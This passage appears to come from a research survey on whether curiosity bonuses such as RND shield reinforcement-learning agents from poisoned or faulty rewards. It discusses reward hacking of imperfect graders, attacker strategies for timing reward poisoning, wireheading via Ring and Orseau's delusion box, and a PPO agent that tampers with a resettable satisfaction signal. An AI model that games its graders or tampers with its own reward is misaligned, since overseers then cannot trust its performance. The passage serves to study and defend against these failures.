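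An entropy bonus with a weight of 0.01 did not stop the models from learning such exploits, and a weight of 0.1 made their output incoherent. In a second task, prompting the model to consider unexplored regions only delayed the exploit. Çağatan and Zhao suggest that varying individual words is not enough and that the model would have to commit to a different course of action for longer. A novelty bonus might encourage this, but they did not test one.

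Such a bonus would probably help more in the boat race than in the second task. Çağatan and Zhao estimate that completing laps also earns more observed reward than the exploit, so a model that discovered this could learn to prefer completing laps. In the second task, a shortcut crosses a tile that carries a penalty, but the observed reward includes the penalty only when a supervisor is present. When the supervisor is absent, the shortcut earns more observed reward than the safe route, so a curious model might find the safe route but would have no reason to keep using it.

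*SAGE* (2025) describes exploration aimed directly at reward hacking. Models asked to rewrite search queries tended to copy the original unchanged, so the method penalised exact copies and prompted the models to try alternatives. The penalty works only if the designer knows the exploit in advance. A novelty bonus doesn't require this, but it also doesn't distinguish an exploit from a good answer.

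The closest test of RND with a faulty reward model used RND's signal as a penalty. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a language model write up to 512 answers to each school maths problem. They then selected the answer scored highest by a reward model, a network trained to score answers. With more answers to choose from, this method increasingly selected ones the reward model had overrated, and accuracy fell from a peak of 78.9 per cent to 71.2 per cent. Yu and colleagues then trained a predictor on typical answers and used its error to lower the scores of unfamiliar ones. With a fixed random network as the predictor's target, as in RND, accuracy with 512 answers rose to 74.9 per cent at the best penalty weight. When the predictor instead learned to match the reward model's internal features, accuracy reached 81.0 per cent.

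This experiment selected answers without training the language model. It still raises a problem for premise 3, because the reward model seems to have been least reliable on unusual answers. A curiosity bonus would add the quantity that Yu and colleagues subtracted, so it would presumably favour the answers the reward model was most likely to overrate. Whether this happens during reinforcement learning has not been tested.

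### A test that would measure the defence

A basic experiment would train four groups of agents, with and without the bonus and on honest and corrupted rewards. If $J$ is a group's average true reward, the benefit and cost of the bonus are

$$\text{protection} = J_{\text{bonus, corrupted}} - J_{\text{no bonus, corrupted}}$$

$$\text{cost} = J_{\text{no bonus, honest}} - J_{\text{bonus, honest}}$$

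Suppose agents without the bonus score 3,500 on uncorrupted rewards and 160 under attack, while agents with it score 3,200 and 1,500. In this invented example, the bonus raises the score by 1,340 under attack and lowers it by 300 otherwise. It would raise the expected score if the probability of an attack were above 300/1,640, or about 18 per cent. The experiment needs the groups trained on uncorrupted rewards because RND and ICM can hinder learning when rewards are plentiful, as *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data* (2025) also reports.

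Another group should receive bonuses of the same average size at random times. Without this comparison, a benefit from any extra reward could look like a benefit from novelty. *Perturbation-based exploration methods in deep reinforcement learning* (2020) reports that even sporadic bonuses greatly improved exploration on several Atari games. Every group should also use the same reward clipping.

The experiment would need to cover a wide range of bonus weights. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) describes raising a count bonus by a factor of 10 to 100, which sped up exploration but could harm stability and long-term performance. Researchers should report the results for every weight tested, because a designer under attack couldn't use true scores to choose the best one.

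Picking the intrinsic reward with the best score can also exaggerate its benefit. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) searched for useful intrinsic rewards by training each candidate with three random seeds per task. The three finalists from one search method all scored lower on ten new seeds, and the top finalist's score dropped from 0.707 to 0.587.

The tasks should be ones that an attacker can poison, since Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues showed that some tasks resist poisoning without any defence. Experiments should also vary the timing of the attack. If the earlier arguments are right, the bonus should help most when the attack is short and comes early, and much less when the attack continues throughout training or begins after the bonus has faded. The attacker should know the bonus formula and its weight, so that it can make each penalty large enough to outweigh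 the bonus or save its budget until the bonus is small. Researchers should record how many rewards the attacker alters, since a curious agent might force it to alter more.

The score should be the true reward of the final policy, measured with the bonus and random exploration turned off. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, judge a defence by its worst-case performance on the true reward. An experiment can approximate the worst case by reporting the lowest average score among the attacks tested.

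Ten runs per group would probably be too few. In the SAC results on Hopper, the reported variance across ten runs was 165 with 0.5 per cent of rewards altered, 1,134 with 1 per cent and 113 with 2 per cent, so results varied most just below the level of corruption at which the learner collapsed. If the bonus had no effect, a difference at least as large as 8 of 10 agents locking in without it and 4 of 10 with it would still occur about 17 per cent of the time. With 20 runs per group and the same proportions (16 against 8), the figure is about 2 per cent.

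*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) is a useful model for this part of the design. Its later rounds used 20 seeds per setting, and Metoyer fixed the predictions and tests before training began. The paper reports all 23 hypotheses, including the 9 that the results did not support.

A version for language models would need a task where the researchers know the right answers but the grader makes mistakes. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes one in which a model replaces each of six digits with a pair of digits and the grader checks only the last pair. Researchers could add RND to this task and measure whether the model gets all six pairs right more often as the grader's reward rises.

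Experiments should also test random errors. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes a grader that accepts 10 per cent of wrong answers and rejects 20 per cent of right ones. Random errors alone would make the test too easy, since *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that the errors of model-based graders are neither uniform nor independent.

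Finally, one group should train on random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that language models can improve even when the reward contains no information about their answers. Two versions of the same model also responded differently to identical answers and random rewards, so the experiment should use more than one starting model.

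## What the agent does when curiosity takes over

If the task reward is worthless and the bonus is large, the agent does whatever earns it the most novelty. In some tasks this is close to what the designer wanted, so the agent would still do fairly well under attack, but in others it is close to the opposite. The protection also depends on premise 4, that attackers and faulty sensors can't easily corrupt the bonus itself.

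### Playing games with curiosity alone

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* covers 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents received no task reward and no signal that a game had ended, and the researchers used game scores only to evaluate them. The bonus was the error in predicting features of the next frame from the current frame and the action. This bonus resembles ICM more than RND, so the study is only indirect evidence about RND.

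The curious agent scored higher than a randomly acting one in 75 per cent of the Atari games when its features were learned as in ICM, and in 70 per cent when they came from a fixed random network. In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent that trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once reached 11 different levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

Curiosity can produce a good score in *Breakout*. The player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and each brick is worth points. As bricks disappear, the pattern on the screen becomes more complicated and harder to predict, so the curiosity bonus rises. When the player runs out of lives, the bricks return to their familiar starting pattern, which earns little bonus. The agent therefore learns to keep the ball in play and collects points along the way.

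According to the study, results like this occur because game designers, like architects and gardeners, are good at guiding people from one new thing to the next. In a game made for people, progress usually means reaching somewhere new. But in some games, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, the curious agent did worse than random play.

In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) also trained agents on the task reward. These agents give a better comparison than random play, which is easy to beat. The table shows the average task reward per step over 100 million frames.

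| Game | Random actions | RND bonus only | Task reward only (PPO) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.007 | 0.079 | 0.058 | 0.074 |
| Seaquest | 0.155 | 0.142 | 0.764 | 1.099 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.0003 | 0.216 | 0.0003 | 4.237 |

In *Breakout*, the agent trained on curiosity alone did better than the one trained on the task reward. In *Seaquest*, a submarine game, it did slightly worse than random actions and earned about a fifth as much as the agent trained on the task reward. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, curiosity alone did far better than the task reward alone, but earned only about 5 per cent of what the two achieved together. A designer who relied on curiosity as a fallback would do well in *Breakout* and badly in *Seaquest*, and might not know in advance which result to expect.

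A curious agent can also find good behaviour and then abandon it. In the original RND experiments on *Montezuma's Revenge* without task reward, four of the five runs in one setting reached a best score of 6,700. But Burda and colleagues note that the agent had no reason to keep handling keys and other objects once doing so became repetitive, so its scores were not consistently high.

### How closely novelty matches the task

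Matusch and colleagues also measured how closely novelty matched reward across 26 combinations of agent and environment, in the three Atari games and a tree-chopping task in *Minecraft*. They calculated three intrinsic objectives from recordings of the agents' behaviour. Input entropy, the closest of the three to what RND encourages, is high when an agent sees many different images about equally often. Information gain measures how much the recordings reveal about how the environment works. Empowerment measures how much the agent's actions influence what it sees next.

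| Correlation with | Input entropy | Information gain | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Similarity to human play | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.66 |

Similarity to human play is the overlap between the images the agent saw and those human players saw. The much higher figures in that row fit the idea that designers lead players to new places. The correlation of 0.54 with task reward is weaker and accounts for only about 29 per cent of the variation. It also varied by game, ranging across the three objectives from 0.48 to 0.91 in *Breakout* and from 0.00 to 0.19 in *Montezuma's Revenge*, although seven agents per game are too few for these per-game figures to be reliable.

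A bonus can affect an agent's behaviour even when the agent also receives the correct task reward. In *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) trained agents on five small grid-world tasks with no bonus, a count-based bonus, an entropy bonus or ICM, with ten runs per setting. They did not test RND. To compare two trained agents, they recorded the share of time each spent on every square and added up the absolute differences. The total is 0 if the agents divide their time identically and 2 if they never use the same squares. Half of this total is the share of its time that one agent would have to spend on different squares to match the other.

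Across the four tasks compared in this way, the differences from the agent without a bonus ranged from 0.27, for ICM in an empty room, to 0.99, for the entropy bonus in a task with two doors. The count-based agents differed from it by 0.40 to 0.62, which means they spent 20 to 31 per cent of their time in different places. Some of this may be ordinary variation, since two agents trained without a bonus would also differ.

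The bonuses often helped. In the smaller of two tasks where the agent had to fetch a key and open a door, agents without a bonus failed to learn in two of ten runs, while the count-based and ICM agents reached the maximum reward earlier. In the larger version, only the count-based agents learned the task, in four of ten runs. But in a task with four connected rooms and a randomly placed goal, all three bonuses lowered the average reward. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues think the bonuses distracted the agents from looking for the goal.

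The researchers also chose the bonus weight separately for each task and method, from values between 0.000001 and 1. A designer with corrupted rewards could not make this choice reliably.

### When novelty works against the goal

In some tasks the right behaviour is repetitive. Suppose a robot has to guard a door in a building with 100 squares of floor and earns a true reward of 1 for every step it spends at the door. An attacker replaces all its rewards with 0, so only a count-based bonus is left. The bonus at the door shrinks with every step the robot stays there, so the robot collects the most bonus by dividing its time evenly over the building. It then spends about 1 per cent of its time at the door and earns a true reward of about 10 in 1,000 steps, compared with 1,000 for a robot that stayed at the door.

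Seeking novelty can also conflict with avoiding hazards. Burda and colleagues noticed that once their RND agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often began to interact with dangerous objects. In *Montezuma's Revenge* it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates and stepped on and off disappearing bridges, which they called "dancing with skulls". They suggest that the bonus stays higher in dangerous situations because these are hard to get into and survive, so the agent has seen fewer of them than safe ones.

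This did little harm, because the agent had already collected its rewards. In an experiment in *Beyond Surprise* (Le, Do and colleagues, 2024), the same attraction hurt the agent's performance. The agent had to cross a grid to a goal without stepping into lava. On a scale where reaching the goal is worth about 100, agents without a bonus averaged 78.0, agents with ICM 56.2 and agents with RND 25.0. The RND results varied widely across the five runs (standard deviation 35). Le and colleagues attribute the drop to the agents' attraction to striking, unpredictable states that kill them. On another task in the study, where the agent needed a key to open a door, RND raised the average from 0 to 48.3.

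Curiosity can also lead agents away from danger. In the 2018 study, they generally learned to avoid dying because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they had already seen many times. So the same kind of bonus can favour survival in one task and oppose it in another, depending on whether the consequences of failure look familiar. In the lava task, the correct reward was too weak to keep many of the RND agents safe. If an attacker had corrupted that reward, the agents would presumably have had even less reason to avoid the lava.

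### The noisy TV

The next problem directly affects premise 4, because something in the environment can distort the curiosity bonus without changing the task reward. The 2018 study tested this in a 3-D maze of nine rooms, with a reward only in the room furthest from the start. An agent trained on this reward alone never found that room. With a curiosity bonus, the agent usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after long training.

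Suppose a television displays either a black or a white image, each with probability one half. An agent predicting the next image can do no better than guess grey. If black is 0 and white is 1, its squared error is always 0.25, and it keeps earning this as its curiosity bonus however long it watches.

RND escapes this trap, because its predictor soon learns the fixed target's output for black and for white, and the bonus disappears.

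This difference mattered in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Burda and colleagues used a version of the game that sometimes repeats the player's previous action at random. An agent with a next-frame prediction bonus kept moving back and forth between two rooms because it could not predict whether its next step would cross the boundary. It scored 400, against 8,152 for RND, whose bonus for moving between the rooms faded once both were familiar.

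RND has more trouble if the television shows a different image each time. The predictor has never trained on the new image, so RND gives a high bonus, as it is designed to. The bonus may still fall a little as the predictor gets better at similar images, but it can take a very long time to disappear.

Several experiments have found this weakness. In *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2021) added an action to *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders* that replaced the next frame with photographs from a standard image collection. Both RND and ICM fell into the trap. Mavor-Parker and colleagues conclude that RND remains vulnerable if the trap contains many novel images. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reports the same failure in a grid world where some cells showed random pixels. RND still spent a lot of time in the noisy half when it received the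 agent's position instead of the pixels, because a position can be unfamiliar even if there is nothing to learn there.

Le and colleagues had an agent search a maze for a red box. The agent carried a television that it could watch at any time, which showed only random noise. PPO without a bonus scored 0.85 out of 1, and RND did worse. Le and colleagues then added a memory of past prediction errors to RND and gave the bonus only for unfamiliar kinds of error. This improved RND's score by about 25 per cent, to 0.9, slightly above plain PPO.

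The damage can be modest. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), a PPO agent with RND spent two to four times as long in the room with the television as an agent that learns by trying to reach a specified goal. Its success rate fell by about 11 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for the other agent. But these agents had an uncorrupted task reward to draw them away from the noise. An agent with a corrupted reward might have nothing to draw it away, and nobody appears to have tested a curiosity bonus with both a corrupted reward and a source of noise.

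A noisy TV can also make curiosity look better than it is. In *Bank Heist*, the player drives a getaway car through mazes, robs banks and avoids the police. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that an ICM agent trained without task reward kept driving in and out of a maze while dropping dynamite, because it could not predict the explosions or where the banks would reappear. Banks sometimes appeared on top of the car, which increased the score. As the score rose, the car covered less of the maze. Some good scores for curiosity-only agents in other games may have similar causes.

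### Bonuses that ignore noise

One remedy is to estimate how unpredictable a situation is and subtract this from the bonus. Mavor-Parker and colleagues train a network to predict both the next observation and the variance of its own errors. The bonus is the squared error minus a multiple of the predicted variance. For the black-and-white television, the squared error and the variance are both 0.25, so the agent gets no bonus for watching if the network is accurate. In *Bank Heist*, the car explored more of the maze with this method but scored lower, because it had been scoring its points in the trap.

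Another remedy is to pay the agent for learning progress. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, the agent has a model that predicts the next observation and a second network that estimates how large the model's error would have been before its latest update. The bonus is

$$r_t^{\mathrm{i}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\varepsilon_t^{\text{before}}\right] - \varepsilon_t^{\text{now}}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the logarithm of the model's mean squared error. If an update halves the error in a new room from 0.4 to 0.2, the bonus is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. In front of the black-and-white television, the error is 0.25 both before and after, so the bonus is 0. It also falls to 0 in a room the model has already mastered.

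The second network is there because errors on noisy observations vary by chance, so comparing two individual errors could make a lucky guess look like progress. *Curiosity-Critic* includes a learning-progress bonus from 1991 that relies on a single earlier error for its comparison. After 35,000 steps, the world model of the agent using this bonus had an average error of 2.94, compared with 2.35 for an agent that had explored at random.

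The newer method did much better. One test used a version of the MountainCar task with three rewards in random places and an extra control that froze the car and showed the agent random readings. The table gives the share of possible positions and speeds that the agents visited, averaged over five runs.

| Bonus | Without noise | With noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
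| Disagreement between several models | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| ICM | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

Learning progress did best with noise, but four of the six other methods in the study explored more than it did when there was no noise. The pattern was similar in a 3-D maze, although the difference without noise was small. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the learning-progress agent reached a meaningful score after about 20 million steps, while RND needed about 50 million.

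These remedies make premise 4 more plausible for random noise, but an attacker could use something else. A screen that kept showing new, easily learned patterns would produce real learning progress, so the agent would have a reason to keep watching even though nothing it learned would help with the task. This is an inference from the formula, and none of these experiments included an attacker who chose what the agent saw.

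### A logging defect that paid for repetition

Novelty signals can also fail because of an ordinary software fault. *The Fly That Stopped* (Moutesidis, 2026) describes one in an automated system that looks for security weaknesses in websites. At each step, the system chose a tool and a target, usually a web address, and part of its reward was for trying something new. To check whether an action was new, the software looked it up in a log of earlier actions.

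For tools whose input was not a web address, the software recorded an empty address. The check for repeats then failed, so the system received the novelty reward every time it reran the same tool.

Moutesidis found the defect by comparing two versions of the system, each of which kept running a single tool that failed every time. The version whose tool left the address empty received a total reward of +44.4, while the one whose tool recorded the address properly received −8.1. The learning versions had already trained on the faulty signal, so correcting the scores afterwards could not repair their behaviour, and Moutesidis had to repeat the whole comparison.

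This novelty reward simply checked a log, and the fault was accidental. RND has no log, but it could fail in a similar way if every observation contained something new and irrelevant, such as a clock or a random session number. The predictor's error on a familiar page might then stay somewhat high on every visit. How much this raised the bonus would depend on how strongly the random target network responded to the few pixels that changed.

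Moutesidis's solution was a scheduler that doesn't learn from rewards. It counts recent failures and uninformative results for each type of tool and page, and makes those choices less likely until the count decays. It repeated itself less than a fixed priority list on six of eight test targets and tied on the other two. In the best case, repeated actions fell from 51 to 18 out of 60. The tests did not show that it found more security weaknesses. A false reward can't train the scheduler, but Moutesidis points out that the scheduler can still make bad choices if the software misreports the results of its actions.

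A curiosity bonus has the same limitation. It makes the agent depend less on the reward channel and more on the observation channel, which is everything between the world and the data the agent receives about it. Whether this helps depends on which channel is easier to corrupt. If a warehouse robot receives its reward over an insecure network but has a well-protected camera, premise 4 is reasonable. An agent that browses the web is worse off, because anyone who can publish a page can influence what it observes, perhaps without any access to its reward. Under the threat model used for most poisoning results, attackers can't alter observations, so premise 4 is true largely by assumption.

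### Removing the bonus's lasting influence

As *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, an uncorrected novelty bonus can also distort the final policy when nobody is attacking. Potential-based shaping, a method from 1999, prevents this. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\phi(s)$, called its potential, and pays the agent for changes in potential:

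$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\phi(s') - \phi(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the state after $s$. The main theorem in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) is that a policy is optimal with this extra reward if and only if it is optimal without it.

The proof comes from adding up the payments. Over an episode of $T$ steps, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and nearly everything cancels:

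$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is 0 at the end of every episode, the total is $-\phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. The extra reward can guide the agent during learning, but it can't make one complete course of action better than another.

Suppose that watching the noisy TV has a potential of 5, everything else has a potential of 0, and $\gamma = 0.99$. An ordinary bonus of 5 per step would make watching forever worth 5/(1 − 0.99) = 500. With potential-based shaping, the agent gets 4.95 when it starts watching and loses 0.05 on every further step. The discounted losses add up to 4.95, so watching forever is worth 0.

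Curiosity bonuses need conversion because they depend on the agent's whole history, not just its current state. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) gives a method for converting any bonus into a potential-based form, and *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) extends this to a broader family called generalised reward matching. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, object that the first method cancels all of an episode's bonuses at the episode's last step, although what the agent learned may still be useful afterwards. They prove a result for potentials that have an upper limit and never fall during training, such as the number of different places visited so far: from some point in training onwards, any policy that is best with the bonus is within a small amount $\epsilon$ of the best policy without it.

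In a test on the standard MountainCar task, the agent lost 1 point per step until the car reached the top of a hill. A bonus for being far from the bottom of the valley encouraged the car to climb, but the agent then learned to avoid the goal, because reaching it would end the bonus. Using the distance as an ordinary potential removed this problem but didn't speed up learning. When the potential was a smoothed record of the furthest distance so far, the agent explored more and learned to reach the goal sooner.

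The theorems describe the best possible policies, which an agent may not find in limited training. In the experiments by Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, generalised reward matching had mixed effects. With it, the entropy-bonus agent's difference from the agent without a bonus fell from 0.99 to 0.55 in the two-door task, but the count-based agent's difference rose from 0.50 to 0.61. Matching also increased the count-based agent's successful runs on the large key-and-door task from four in ten to six in ten.

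The correction has a serious drawback when the reward is poisoned. The theorem holds for every reward function, including a false one, so if an attacker has changed the rewards to make a bad policy optimal, that policy is still optimal after the designer adds a corrected bonus.

A permanent bonus resists poisoning only because it overrides the reported reward, whether the report is true or false. In both of the worlds described earlier, the channel reports 1 for left and −10 for right, but right is truly worth 10 in world A and −10 in world B. Suppose the agent also receives a permanent, uncorrected bonus of 12 for going right. Right then totals 2, so the agent always chooses it. The agent earns a true 10 per step in world A, where the reported reward is false, but loses 10 per step in world B, where it is accurate. With a corrected bonus, the agent would settle on left in both worlds, which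 is the best choice in B but earns 9 less per step than going right in A.

A corrected bonus can still help against an attack that ends early, since it guides exploration during training. But if the false reward never changes, the result from Lidayan and colleagues implies that, late in training, any policy that is best with the bonus scores within $\epsilon$ of the maximum on the attacker's reward.

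## Agents that can tamper with their own signals

An agent can also corrupt its reward through its own actions. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, warn that reinforcement learning gives capable agents an incentive to "shortcut the reward sensor for maximum reward". This is usually called wireheading, a name that comes from 1950s experiments in which rats went without food to press a lever that stimulated the reward centres of their brains (Hibbard, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, 2014).

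Premise 4 is that an agent's own actions have little effect on its curiosity bonus. A thought experiment from 2011 seems to support this, because only the knowledge-seeking agent in it resists tampering.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau imagine a box that sits between the world and the agent. At each step the agent sends an action to the world and a program to the box. The world's response passes through this program before the agent sees it. At first the program changes nothing, but the agent can replace it with one that outputs anything, including any reward.

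The agents are versions of AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every program that might be generating its observations, gives each a prior weight, and discards those that contradict its history. It takes the action with the highest expected utility. Ring and Orseau compare four agents that differ only in their utility and in how they weight the future, and assume that each has explored enough to think the box probably exists.

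**The reward-seeking agent** programs the box to output the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to the box existing, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if the agent would get a perfect reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box once

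$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If $\bar r$ is 0.5, the agent needs to be about 67 per cent sure that the box exists. Exploration can bring $P$ as close to 1 as the agent likes, which makes this agent more likely to tamper. A curiosity bonus would presumably help a reward-seeking agent find the box sooner.

**The goal-seeking agent** gets a utility of 1 when its observations show that it has reached a goal, and each step of delay halves that value. If the real goal is five steps away and the box can fake the right observation in one step, the agent uses the box when $P$ exceeds $2^{1-5}$, or about 6 per cent.

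The prediction-seeking agent gets a reward of 1 for each observation it predicts correctly. The real world is complicated, so the agent makes errors when predicting it, and avoids these errors by programming the box to output something simple.

**The knowledge-seeking agent** tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can. Its utility is $-\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the total prior weight of the worlds that fit its history $h$, measured a fixed number of steps in the future. Suppose it starts with 16 equally likely worlds, 8 of which contain a box that lets it replace its observations with the output of its own program. Finding the box reduces $\rho(h)$ to 1/2. If the agent then uses the box, $\rho(h)$ stays at 1/2, because all 8 remaining worlds predict the same output. If it observes the real world instead, three yes-or-no observations that each rule out half of the remaining worlds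 reduce $\rho(h)$ to 1/16. Its utility is then −1/16 instead of −1/2, so it doesn't use the box.

Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent "will not consistently use" the box, though it may still try it. Their argument assumes that the agent already knows the true environment, but they expect an agent that has to learn the environment to behave similarly.

They also consider what happens if the world can rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, a reward-seeking agent with a box receives 1 at every step for as long as its code stays intact, so its best policy is the same as for an agent that cares only about survival. The knowledge-seeking agent has to survive too, but survival alone doesn't give it new information.

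### What the argument assumes

The argument holds only if the agent can predict the box's output, which it can because it wrote the program, has unlimited computing power, and can't make the program produce truly random output. There must also be something left to learn outside the box. Once only one of the 16 worlds remains, $\rho(h)$ can't fall any further, and the agent has no reason to prefer the real world.

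The utility $-\rho(h)$ also measures knowledge only if the world is deterministic. If the agent watches a coin it already knows is fair, each toss halves $\rho(h)$, the probability of the agent's history. After ten tosses $\rho(h)$ is about a thousandth of what it was, although the agent has learned nothing about how the world works. A box with access to a random source would therefore attract the agent indefinitely.

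Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, showed this weakness in small mazes. One tile gave a reward on 75 per cent of the steps an agent spent there. In one set of runs, the agents' model of the maze lacked only this tile's location. Once they had found the tile, the only thing they could not predict was whether it would give a reward at each step. Agents designed to seek improbable observations therefore stayed there, although their objective did not include the reward.

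An alternative utility avoids the problem by measuring how much each observation reduces the agent's uncertainty about which world it is in. If the agent has two equally likely hypotheses and an observation shows which is true, it gains one bit. It gains nothing from another toss of a coin known to be fair. Orseau and colleagues, in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, prove that an agent with this utility doesn't treat noise as information and learns to predict even the results of actions it doesn't take. Aslanides and colleagues tested a version of this agent in a maze whose layout was also unknown. It walked past the reward dispenser and had explored more than 90 per cent of the maze by step 440.

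### Hibbard's objections

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, objects that the arguments about the reward-seeking, goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents "are not complete proofs though they are written formally". Ring and Orseau don't claim otherwise; they call their results "statements" and "arguments". The argument about the knowledge-seeking agent is no more rigorous. Orseau, in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proves that such an agent explores optimally in the long run for some ways of weighting the future, but that result is about exploration in general.

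Hibbard also objects that the knowledge-seeking agent has a very specialised utility and way of weighting the future. People build agents to do particular jobs, and an agent that seeks only knowledge does none of them. Hibbard's 2014 book adds that such an agent might still take harmful actions its designers didn't intend, because these can help it gain knowledge.

Hibbard proposes defining an agent's utility in terms of its learned model of the world instead of its observations. In one example, the agent scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses a hidden variable. It can overwrite its own observations, but it leaves them alone because without the evidence they provide it would guess correctly only half the time, compared with 99 per cent of the time if it keeps watching. The method requires the designer to describe the right variable well enough for the agent to find it in a model it hasn't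 learned yet. Hibbard also notes that in a deterministic world, the agent would have no reason to keep watching once its model was accurate.

### Why the result does not carry over to RND

RND rewards unfamiliar observations, even when the agent can learn nothing about the world from them. For example, an agent could program the box to turn a step counter into a different picture every time. An ideal knowledge-seeking agent could work out every picture in advance, so it could not rule out any possible worlds by watching them. RND's predictor receives only the picture, not the program, and has never trained on that picture, so its error is high and the agent gets a bonus.

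The table compares what the box would be worth to each kind of agent. The RND column is an inference from the formula.

| Output of the box | Utility $-\rho(h)$ | Reduction in uncertainty | RND bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same picture every time | No gain | No gain | Fades quickly |
| New pictures from the agent's own program | No gain | No gain | Stays high while the pictures are unfamiliar |
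| Truly random pictures | Endless gain | No gain once the agent knows they are random | Stays high while the pictures are unfamiliar |

Ring and Orseau also mention a surprise-seeking agent, which gets a utility of 1 whenever an observation differs from its prediction. They say that it can't use the box to maximise its utility either. This agent seems more like RND than the knowledge-seeking agent does, but it resists the box for the same reason, because it can predict what its own program will do.

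A real RND agent might never find such a box, because it learns by trial and error and would have to stumble on a suitable program before the bonus could reinforce its use. The pictures would also have to vary enough to stay unfamiliar. The closest evidence is the noisy-TV experiment by Mavor-Parker and colleagues, in which new photographs trapped RND agents.

Some agents might be able to tamper with the task reward but not with the pictures or the bonus. If such an agent could set the task reward to 1 at every step, whatever else it did, only the bonus would favour one action over another, and the agent would behave like the curiosity-only agents described earlier.

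### A satisfaction signal that the agent can reset

These arguments are about ideal agents. Metoyer's *Satisfied, Not Solving* (November 2026) tested tampering in an ordinary learner, PPO. The main task was DoorKey, a small grid world where the agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The reward for reaching the goal is nearly 1 if the agent is quick and 0.1 if it takes all 640 steps.

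The agent also received an intrinsic reward modelled on hunger. It had three needs: to explore, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need started every episode at 0.5 and grew by a small amount per step, up to a maximum of 1. Seeing a new view lowered the need to explore by 0.1, while picking up an object or opening a door removed that need entirely. The total drive $D$ was the sum of the squares of the three needs, and the intrinsic reward was the fall in $D$ at each step. At the start $D$ is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, so picking up the key straight away gives a reward of about 0.25.

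In some runs, Metoyer gave the agent a way to tamper. An action that normally did nothing instead reset all three needs to zero, which earned the agent its entire current drive as reward. Each row of the table gives the number of runs, out of 20, in which the agent learned the task. Normalisation, a common step in PPO, rescales the advantages in each batch of experience to a standard size.

| Task and growth of needs per step | Normalisation | Without reset | With reset |
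|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 1/160 | On | 20 | 1 |
| DoorKey, 1/160 | Off | 20 | 0 |
| DoorKey, 1/40 | On | 11 | 1 |
| DoorKey, 1/40 | Off | 20 | 0 |
| KeyCorridor, 1/160 | On | 20 | 0 |

Across the four DoorKey settings, the agent solved the task in 71 of 80 runs without the reset and in 2 of 80 with it. KeyCorridor is a similar task in which the agent has to fetch a ball from behind a locked door.

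With normalisation on, agents trained on the DoorKey task reward alone succeeded in 11 of 20 runs. The satisfaction signal therefore helped considerably when the agent couldn't tamper with it, but was worse than no signal when it could.

### Why solving the task paid more

The intrinsic reward has a strict limit. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the payments cancel until only the first and last drives remain:

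$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left(D_t - D_{t+1}\right) = D_0 - D_T \le D_0 = 0.75$$

An agent that keeps pressing the reset collects only a small reward each time, equal to the growth in its needs since the last press, and it has already received negative rewards for that growth. Metoyer proves that the limit also holds with discounting, for any policy, with or without the reset.

An agent that never reaches the goal therefore earns at most 0.75 in total. It could instead press the reset once for 0.75 and then walk to the goal, which takes 17 steps in a typical layout and earns about 0.98. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task. In the settings with a reset, an agent could always earn a discounted total of at least 1.46 by tampering once or twice and then solving the task, so the best policy does both.

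The payments cancel much as they do in potential-based shaping, and here too the mathematics describes only the best policy, which PPO didn't find.

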